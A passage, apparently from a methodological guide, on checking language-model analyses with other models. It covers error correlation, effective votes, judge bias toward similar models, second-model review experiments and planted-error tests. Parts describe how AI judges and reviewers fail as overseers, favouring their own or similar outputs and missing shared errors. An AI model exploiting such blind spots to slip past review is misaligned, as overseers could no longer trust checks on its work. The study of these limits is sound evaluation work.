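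Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Someone who used one to confirm the other's answers would have learned almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from the 20 in the study, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are mistakes, because weak applicants should do badly everywhere, but an applicant rejected by all 20 models has not had 20 independent assessments.

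Measuring similarity fairly requires a correction for accuracy, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that makes this correction, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

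Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the 300-question example, the correlated models agree on 228 questions (0.760) and the independent ones on 196 (0.653). CAPA for the correlated pair is (0.760 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.31, where 0 would mean independence. If the models report a probability for each option, the full version of the measure uses those probabilities instead of only the chosen answers. With this measure too, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

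Goel, Strüber and colleagues use "AI oversight" to mean using models to grade or train other models when people can't keep up. To study grading, they had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The effect also appeared between similar models from different families, so picking a judge from another company doesn't reliably remove it.

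Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judging model accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes, so it overrates weaker models. It also marks down right answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates stronger models.

### Effective votes

A panel of models with correlated errors provides as much information as a smaller number of independent models. The formula for this number comes from survey research, where people on the same street often give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of people chosen separately.

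Score each of k models 1 if it gets a question wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average score is the share of the panel that is wrong. If every model's score has variance σ² and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, then:

variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] ÷ k² = (σ² ÷ k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The term kσ² comes from the models individually, and k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. For n independent models the variance would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

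n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

When the correlation ρ is 0, all k votes count, and when it is 1, the panel is worth one vote. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes, n, approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size provides at most 2.5 effective votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of statements and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

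The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best, Qwen3-32B. On this test, using the panel was therefore better, on average, than picking a member at random. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent models with the same error rates reached about 94%. On two similar tests, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than its best member.

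All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. They were unanimously wrong on the other 29, whereas models that erred independently would almost never have all been wrong together. Unanimity is still informative. The majority was wrong on 280 items, and at least one model dissented on 251 of these, so flagging every item with any dissent gives a recall of 90%. But a checker using this rule would have to investigate 681 of the 1,000 items, with a precision of only 37%.

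Ambiguity in the statements doesn't explain most of the overlap. Kohli found only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Many of the statements are ambiguous, though, and some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Changing the prompt did not help either. Rewording it, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy improved the panel's score by 0.2 points. Removing Gemini, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, improved it by 1.3 points. (Models that discuss a question before they vote influence one another directly, which the section on multi-agent debate covers.)

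### When the vote loses to the best model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) also found that a panel scored below its best member. Fifteen models without web access answered 305 four-option legal questions that experts had reviewed. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

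Majority voting looks more useful in Manrique and colleagues' scores than in their conclusion. They conclude that it does not help because the models fail together, but the average model was right about 75% of the time, and only four of the 15 beat the vote. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as Gemini. A vote among models this unequal could be less accurate than the best one even if their errors overlapped less.

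At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The figure is therefore little evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote fails. It also doesn't help a checker who can't tell which model to believe.

The study also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the groups reflected ability more than which company made the model. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more often with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this pattern arises because accurate models are more often both right, and the comparison did not correct for accuracy. Opus and Gemini would both be right on about 79% of the questions even if their answers were independent, compared with only about 34% for the two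 weakest models.

The hardest questions show where some shared errors come from. Several were about documents missing from the prompt, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. In another, one answer option gave the same percentage as thirty in words and 10% in figures. Models also tended to choose a specific, plausible-sounding answer over options such as "none of the above". Missing documents and faulty questions would mislead any panel of models, however different its members.

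### A panel that beat every member

A panel of AI judges at Amazon was only slightly more independent, but it was more accurate than any of its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used the panel to check labels on 12,726 synthetic product listings. Each judge decided whether a listing's text supported, contradicted or left open a claim, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The panel had 21 judges, made up of seven models with three different prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives 21 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 effective votes. The panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge.

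The researchers' method for setting the right answers favoured the panel. The program that created the listings had already labelled each claim. When the panel's majority matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of the listings, the researchers accepted the label without human review, so the panel was automatically scored as correct. An expert decided the rest. To test the accepted labels, another annotator rechecked 400 of them and overturned 12. After adjusting for how many listings had unanimous votes, Scarinci and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of the accepted labels were wrong. Correcting for this would lower the panel's score to about 93%, and could narrow its lead over the best judge but not widen it.

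Unanimous votes were more reliable than in Kohli's test. The annotator overturned none of the 100 unanimous votes in the sample, which suggests a true error rate below about 3%, compared with Kohli's 9.1%. The tasks may explain the difference. Checking whether a listing says a stand is silver usually means finding the words, while Kohli's models had to decide what a statement implies.

Panels with the same number of effective votes can score higher or lower than their members. In the earlier example with 30 questions, three models were each right 80% of the time, every pair shared three errors, and the vote scored 70%. Now suppose that all three models give the same wrong answer to the same three questions, and that each makes its other three errors on questions the other two get right. Each model's accuracy and the number of errors each pair shares are unchanged, so the correlation is still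 0.375. But the majority is now wrong on only three questions, so the vote scores 90%. The result differs because the vote depends on how many models are wrong on each question, and the formula only summarises how errors overlap between pairs.

Whether a vote helps also depends on how much the members differ in strength. In the study of teams from the previous section, groups of strong models with similar accuracy usually beat their best member, though by small margins. This result and SynthAVE's are reasonable evidence that a vote can help, as long as the checker doesn't count 21 matching answers as 21 independent confirmations.

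### Why measures of overlap differ

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, which seems to contradict the 60% from Helm. Much of the gap comes from what each percentage is a percentage of. The correlated pair from the example with 300 questions can produce very different numbers:

| What the measure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
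| Same wrong answer, out of questions both got wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 18 ÷ 30 | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, out of questions the first got wrong | 18 ÷ 60 | 30% |
| Correlation between errors, whichever wrong option each chose (Kohli) | (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 | 0.375 |
| Agreement beyond chance (Goel, Strüber and colleagues) | 0.107 ÷ 0.347 | 0.31 |
| Wrong answers, out of all agreed answers | 18 ÷ 228 | 7.9% |

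Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues started from all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. In the example, that change alone lowers the figure from 60% to 30%. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as repeated only if Llama gave it consistently across repeated samples. If the second model in the example were consistent on half of the errors it shares with the first, the figure would fall to 15%.

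The format of the questions also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. On Helm, two models that both get a question wrong have only three wrong options to choose from, so they will often pick the same one by chance. The questions in Tan and colleagues' test were open, with many possible wrong answers, so independent models would rarely give the same one. Even 9.6% may be well above chance.

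The 9.6% comes from one pair of models, the second much larger than the first, while the 60% is an average over all pairs among 71 models. Neither figure can be applied to a different pair of models answering questions on a topic such as welfare policy.

### Choosing models

The second model should be at least as strong as the first on the kind of question being asked, or many of its objections will be wrong. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained a detector to find errors that Qwen2.5 7B made consistently, using the internal states of both Qwen and a second model. The table shows how the choice of second model affected the detector's AUROC.

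| Second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (same family, smaller) | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (different family, smaller) | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (same family, larger) | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (different family, larger) | 0.879 |

A larger model helped more than one from a different family, and a model that was both larger and from a different family helped most. This result came from a single set of science questions, and a detector that reads internal states differs from a person comparing answers. Still, size and family can be chosen without running any tests, so they are a sensible place to start.

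Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different families helps. In SynthAVE, three models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%. Adding models therefore helped more than rewording the prompt, but each family had only one model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing families. Kohli's panel included different models from the same company, and using different companies' models helped only slightly. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. Both the most correlated pair (Claude and Gemini, 0.60) and the least correlated pair (Gemini and Llama 4 Scout, 0.16) were from different companies.

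A few models are enough. In Kohli's panel, two models gave 1.45 effective votes on average, three gave 1.69, five gave 1.96 and all nine gave 2.18. After the third model, a checker will usually learn more by supplying a missing document or tracing a claim to its source than by asking another model.

### Estimating the correlation

A checker who uses the same models regularly can measure how much their errors overlap. This takes a set of questions with known answers that resemble the ones in the analyses, such as conclusions from past reports that someone has since verified. The checker puts every question to each model separately and records which answers are wrong. For two models:

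ρ = (b − e₁e₂) ÷ √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here b is the share of questions that both models get wrong, and e₁ and e₂ are their individual error rates. If each model gets 40 of 200 questions wrong, and both get 20 of the same questions wrong, then b is 0.10 and each error rate is 0.20. The correlation ρ is (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.375, and the pair has 2 ÷ 1.375 = 1.45 effective votes. With more than two models, the checker calculates ρ for every pair and uses the average in the formula.

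Kohli's estimate for nine models stabilized after about 200 to 300 questions. An estimate for one pair is less certain because it isn't averaged with other pairs. In the example, 200 questions give a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.22 to 0.53. Models that are seldom wrong need a larger sample because the calculation depends on the few questions that both models get wrong.

The same records also give a direct estimate of how often agreed answers are wrong. If the two models agree on 152 of the 200 questions and 12 of those answers are wrong, the error rate is 7.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. This rate is more useful than ρ for deciding whether to accept a conclusion, since ρ mainly helps in deciding whether to add another model.

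The checker should reread the questions that every model got wrong before counting them, because the recorded answer may be wrong. The measurement applies only to the models and the kind of question in the sample, so the checker needs to repeat it when a provider replaces a model or the analyses move to a new subject.

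## Having a second model review the finished analysis

The second model reads the finished analysis and lists its faults, whereas the models in the last two sections answered the question without seeing the first model's work. Review can uncover problems that a comparison of answers would miss, such as a contradiction between two pages or a correct conclusion drawn from evidence that doesn't support it. The weakness of review is that the second model reads a fluent argument for the conclusion before forming its own view.

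Whoever sets up the review decides whether to run it in the conversation that produced the text or in a new one, whether to use the same model or a different one, whether to show the reviewer the original request, and whether to run one pass or several.

### An experiment on all four choices

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, varied each of these. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, such as false facts, contradictions or missing parts. Opus reviewed the texts under four conditions, and three outside models reviewed them under six. Three runs per condition made 900 sessions. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 planted errors. The averages below leave out 14 failed sessions and one run of 30 sessions whose records Song could not verify.

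| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, same conversation | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus, same conversation, second review | Whole conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Opus, new session | Text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Opus, new session | Text and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
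| GPT-5.4 | Text and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged the scores, so the average F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. Precision is also lower than it should be because findings of real faults that nobody had planted counted as false alarms.

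GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, but this was not significantly better than the 28.6% for Opus in a new session. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two are equally good.

Song worked alone and published the study as a preprint, before peer review. Nobody checked the program's matches by hand, and it could credit a reviewer with finding an error just for naming the right line, whatever the reviewer said about it. The program also looked for words from the Korean description of each error, but 20 of Opus's 30 new-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted what Opus found. The outside models differed from Opus in skill as well as origin, so GPT-5.4 may have done well because it is a good reviewer rather than because it is a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was just as independent and scored no higher than Opus in a new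 session.

### Same conversation or a new one

The evidence for moving a review to a new session is weak. The usual argument is that a reviewer in the original session can still see the exchange that led to the error. The first version of Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a new session beat a single review in the original one, but the corrected version no longer finds a significant difference (28.6% against 27.1%).

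Asking for a second review in the same conversation did significantly worse than a new session, with an F1 of 21.7%. The prompt told Opus that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it had not mentioned. If Song scored the second list separately from the first, as the figures suggest, some of the drop comes from that instruction, because it gave Opus a reason not to repeat its earlier findings.

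Letting a model rewrite its answer adds another risk. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) recounts experiments by Jie Huang and colleagues in which models revised their own answers without outside feedback. The models tended to become less accurate, because they changed right answers to wrong ones at least as often as the reverse. Self-correction works better when reliable feedback is available, such as a test result, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A checker should therefore ask for a list of faults and decide which to accept, rather than ask for a corrected version.

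### The same model or another

Models tend to favour their own writing. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed this in 2024 for judgements of summaries. Their result is a reason to expect a model to review its own work leniently, although rating a summary too highly is not the same as missing an error in it.

In Song's experiment, the best reviewer depended on the kind of text. On code, Opus in a new session had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, all six conditions with an outside reviewer (30.1% to 42.1%) beat all four with Opus (17.4% to 24.5%). A tutorial is closer than code to a written analysis, so the tutorial result favours an outside reviewer. But there were only ten tutorials, Song did not test the difference for significance, and the reviews in English may account for part of it.

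The choice of outside model can matter a great deal. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as a mismatch between methods and results, and ranged from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each model reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee's report and once with 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of errors each model found in the astrophysics papers.

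| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Detailed instructions helped the weaker reviewers most, but even a small change of prompt can help. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), asking two weaker models to verify the manuscript instead of reviewing it raised their recall of 145 planted errors from 12.1% to 22.2%.

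### What the reviewer gets to see

An analysis can depart from its brief without containing any visible error, for example by reporting all visits to a library when the client asked about children's visits. A reviewer that sees only the analysis can't detect the mismatch.

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured the effect with 423 faults planted in 47 design documents. Each document came with a scripted conversation in which a developer and a model agreed on what to build. Some faults were agreed decisions that the document left out. Others contradicted a requirement stated only in the conversation, such as a command that should expire after 60 seconds but lasts five minutes in the document. The rest could be seen from the document alone. Claude Opus reviewed every document in new sessions, three times with the conversation and three times without.

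| Type of fault | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is by design, because Farrag discarded any conflict that a reader of the document alone could detect. The other two rows are more informative. Reading the conversation exposed many more omissions and barely reduced the detection of faults visible in the document.

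In Song's experiment, by contrast, Opus and both Gemini models scored slightly higher without the request, though the differences may be due to chance. The errors in that experiment also included false facts and contradictions, which a reviewer can find without knowing what the client asked for. On balance, the reviewer should have the request. A list of the agreed requirements may work as well as the whole conversation, though Farrag did not test one.

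The reviewer also needs the sources. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found only 18.2% of the citation errors, while Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found 46.7% by fetching and reading the cited papers. Skepthical had no such lead on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned that literature. Tools also helped with numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, where Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% by reading alone and 91.1% when it could also write and run programs.

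The prompt for the second model should leave out any verdict from an earlier reviewer. Pavlíček and colleagues cite evidence that a model's judgement shifts toward a score in its prompt, even when the model is told to ignore it.

### One pass or several

In the first run of Song's experiment, one review by Opus in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two new-session reviews by Opus found significantly fewer, 64 (42.7%). Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors to its 82 on the 29 texts without a failed session, which was not a significant difference. So a second model helped, but much of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 itself rather than from combining two models. The first run was also Opus's best by far, and across all runs the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors. Adding Gemini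 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain from pooling reviews. The researchers planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best reviewer found 71.6% of the errors, while six models together found 83.3%. But this compares six reviews with one, and running the best reviewer six times would also have found more errors than running it once.

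How the reviewer reads the text also affects what it finds. The best reviewer in that study was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, a program that goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt, it found 59.8% of the errors. For errors of reasoning, the kind that matter most here, the program raised the share found from 36.8% to 68.4%. The summary lets the reviewer compare a claim with a definition or claim from many pages earlier.

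More elaborate procedures don't always help. Farrag also tested Google's five-stage review workflow on the documents alone, and it found 44.9% of all the planted faults. A single review found 50.4% in a fifth of the time. Three separate single reviews together found 54.4%, but they left the reader with about 69 findings per document, counting duplicates.

### Letting a second stage overrule the first

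A second stage that can change the first model's answer will make some correct answers wrong as well as correcting wrong ones. Pavlíček and colleagues counted both kinds of change in a test of 300 real-world claims. Each claim came with a fixed set of evidence, and models judged whether that evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. No model could search for more evidence, so a second stage could add judgement but no information.

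In the second stage, one model quotes passages that bear on the claim and another looks for counter-evidence. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it is meant to support, and the program accepts the quotation only if the auditor's reading matches the proposing model's. If no quotation passes, the first verdict stands.

A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims by itself. Using the same model in every role of the second stage raised this to 195, correcting 16 wrong verdicts but making seven correct ones wrong. However, a majority vote over five runs of the model, with the passages in a different order each time, was right on 196 claims and took a similar amount of computation.

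The choice of auditor affected the results most. Changing the auditor's size changed whether the second stage was right on about a fifth of the claims, while changing the models that proposed quotations did so on 8% to 10%. Using an auditor from another company didn't make the second stage more independent. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. The largest gain came from having the smaller Qwen model, which decided more readily, audit the bigger one, which often declined to decide. Together they were right on 186 claims, up from 156 for the bigger model alone, but the smaller model was also right on 186 by itself. The models were compressed, and each arrangement ran only once.

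Checking that a quotation is genuine does not show that it is relevant. In one case, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the researchers had deliberately withheld the real evidence. An unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both of the small model's proposing roles quoted this passage as refuting the claim. The small auditor agreed and the program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but the larger auditor rejected it.

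### False alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues report that most reviewers had false-positive rates below 10% on copies of the research papers without planted errors. Mathematics was the main source of false positives. People who used OpenAIReview on their own papers gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike, and complained mostly about false positives and nitpicking.

Deciding whether a whole piece of work is correct seems much harder. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, judge code that AI agents had submitted as finished. Half of it was wrong, and the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. These were hard cases, because the agents had missed the errors in their own code, and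 code differs from prose. Still, the result is a reason not to ask a reviewer for a simple pass or fail.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three older open models went to the other extreme, claiming to find "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read. One did so for almost every article. Some of those claims may be right, but flagging nearly every article doesn't help anyone decide what to check.

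High precision is hard to achieve when checking for invented citations because they are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) assumes that 2% of the citations in a typical set of conference papers are invented. If a tool caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, which is close to the best result for a standalone tool in that study, only a quarter of its flags would be correct. Asking the reviewer to quote the flagged passage and explain the fault makes each flag quicker to check.

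Asking the second model to list everything it notices can keep it from leaving out errors it has found. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system named only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, and some of the rest appeared in its working notes but not in its final review.

### Estimating the errors still missed

The overlap between two reviewers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many errors neither found. The method is called capture-recapture and comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If one reviewer finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂ and both find m of the same ones, then:

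estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The second reviewer found n₂ errors, including m of the n₁ errors on the first list. If that list is a fair sample of all the errors, the second reviewer found a share m ÷ n₁ of them, and dividing n₂ by this share gives the total.

In the first run of Song's experiment, Opus found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The estimated total is 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102. The two lists contain 85 different errors, so a checker would conclude that about 17 remained. In fact there were 150 errors, and 65 remained.

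The estimate is too low because it shrinks as the overlap between reviewers grows, and these two tended to find the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Opus had found (62.5%), but only 29 of the 94 that Opus had missed (31%). If the reviewers had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common instead of 35.

The estimate of the total number of errors can be too low even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose a text has 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50 in total. They will share 32 easy ones and two hard ones by chance, so the estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, when the true number is 100. An error that neither reviewer can see doesn't affect the calculation. With similar reviewers, the checker should therefore treat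 the estimate as a minimum.

If the reviewers have different jobs, the estimate can be too high instead. A reviewer that checks calculations and another that checks citations will find few of the same errors, however thorough they are. The estimate is also unreliable when the counts are small. If one reviewer finds four errors and the other finds five, the estimate is 10 if they have two errors in common and 20 if they have one. Before counting, the checker should confirm that each finding is a real error, since false alarms distort both reviewers' totals and the number of errors they share.

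### Planting errors in one's own texts

The checker can measure recall directly by planting errors in an analysis that someone has already verified against its sources. The errors should resemble the ones the checker is worried about. In an analysis of the library's falling visitor numbers, for example, the checker could change "may have contributed to" to "caused", use total visits as evidence about children's visits, or alter a figure in the summary but not in the table. If other sentences depend on the altered one, the checker should edit them too, or the contradiction will reveal the error. For each error, the checker should record the location, the old and new wording, and why the new wording is wrong.

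Zubeldia and colleagues put no more than four errors in any copy of a paper, because a text full of mistakes would be unrealistic. They also had every reviewer read a clean copy to count false alarms. Farrag tested the models that graded the reviews by mixing descriptions of faults that were not in the documents with descriptions of the real ones. The models credited reviewers with finding only 26 of the 2,256 made-up faults.

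The reviewer should get the same prompt as in ordinary use, with no hint that the text contains planted errors. If it finds 14 of 20 planted errors, its recall is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 48% to 85%, so a useful measurement requires several texts. Recall gives another estimate of how many errors remain. If the same reviewer finds seven genuine errors in a new analysis, there are probably about 7 ÷ 0.70 = 10 in all, so about three remain, provided genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

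### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors are often easier to find than errors a model makes on its own. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared the two on 42 hardware designs. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 bugs that a language model had introduced on its own, but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operator in correct code. The language model's bugs may be harder to see because they sit in code generated to look right.

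The difference was larger for answers drawn from databases. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), checks that relied on a model's judgement stopped 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, while the overall score stopped 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. The gap overstates how much better the system catches planted errors, because it was already stopping at least a third of those answers before the errors were added.

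Awkward wording can also reveal a planted error. People who read 50 of the contradictions that a language model wrote for *Beyond Imitation* (2026) judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. Farrag's reviewers found nearly nine in ten of the planted faults that were visible in the documents, but only three to five of 11 faults that developers had later corrected in real designs.

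Some planted errors are harder to catch than most real ones, because whoever plants them can make them as subtle as they like. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models caught nearly all the easy errors planted in legal citations, but only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hard ones in court opinions. The hard ones cited the right case but the wrong passage, and models often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic.

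Models can also find real errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 errors in retracted mathematics and computer science papers, compared with 21.1% for the best earlier result. Google was testing its own model on a small set, and the errors were already public. A checker can build a similar set from the original versions of past analyses with known mistakes, and use it alongside planted errors.

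## Changing the question to see whether the answer holds

A checker who has only one model can still look for both signs of a brittle inference by editing the question. The answer should stay the same after edits that keep the meaning, such as a paraphrase, a different order of options, an irrelevant extra fact or a new name for the town. It should change, or at least become less certain, after edits that remove or reverse a premise.

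Neither kind of edit is enough by itself. A model that recommends every project it reads about will give the same answer after any paraphrase, and a model that picks a new answer whenever the text changes will respond to every missing premise. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, combine the two tests in one score. (By "self-consistency" they mean that a model's behaviour matches its explanation, not that repeated samples agree.)

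score = flip rate after strong edits − flip rate after negligible edits

A model that never changes its answer scores 0 (0 − 0), as does one that always changes it (100 − 100). To score well, a model has to change its answer after strong edits and keep it after negligible ones.

### One analysis, eight edits

Suppose a model has written this for a town council:

> Oakfield School opened a free breakfast club in January. Absences fell from 600 days in the autumn term to 450 in the spring term. Absences at Hillside School, which has no club, stayed at about 580. The club probably reduced absences at Oakfield.

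The checker gives the model the first three sentences in a new conversation and asks whether the club reduced absences. The model answers "probably", "probably not" or "the evidence does not show", and states a probability. Before testing any edits, the checker writes down how each one should affect the answer.

| Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Give the same figures in different words | No change |
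| Put the Hillside figures first | No change |
| List the three options in reverse order | No change |
| Rename Oakfield as Elmbridge | No change |
| Add that Oakfield repainted its hall in January | No change |
| Delete the sentence about Hillside | Lower probability |
| Say that Hillside's absences fell from 580 to 430 | "The evidence does not show" |
| Move the club's opening to May, after the spring term | "Probably not" |

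If the model still answers "probably" after the last two edits, its answer doesn't depend on the comparison or the dates. It may be based on a general belief that breakfast clubs help. That belief could well be true, but then the council's figures add no support to the conclusion.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the answer should change. Le and colleagues give the example of reasoning edited to call bacon a vegetable instead of a meat, which greatly changes the meaning but doesn't affect the answers to some questions.

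Apparently harmless edits can also change the question. Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *CHAIN-OF-CODE COLLAPSE*, rewrote 100 programming problems in several ways meant to preserve their logic, such as retelling them as stories or adding a "distracting" condition, for example that the input is a palindrome. Another model rated how well the rewrites preserved the logic. The stories averaged 8.9 out of 10, but the problems with a distracting condition averaged only 3.8. Some answers counted as failures may therefore be reasonable answers to a different problem. Rewriting lowered accuracy by up to 42.1% in some cases and raised it by up to 35.3% in others, so a changed answer can also be an improvement.

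### Rerunning the unchanged question

Checkers often forget to measure how much a model's answer varies when the question stays the same. If the model gives a different answer to five of 20 paraphrases, its inference looks brittle, but the checker also needs to run the original wording 20 times. If one of those runs also gives a different answer, the rewording may not account for all five changes.

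If paraphrasing made no difference, the six flips among the 40 runs would, by chance, split at least as unevenly as five to one between the two groups of 20 about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.18). This is not enough evidence to call the inference brittle, but it doesn't show that the inference is stable either. With 40 runs in each group and the same flip rates (ten flips against two), p would be about 0.025.

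Each paraphrase should be worded differently, because 20 runs of the same paraphrase test only that wording. Both groups should also be compared with the same reference answer, preferably the most common answer from an earlier batch of runs. If the reference is instead the single answer in the original analysis, and that answer was an unlikely sample, nearly every run will look like a flip.

Researchers who have run this control have usually found that rewording a prompt changes the answer more than repeating it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeats of the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases.

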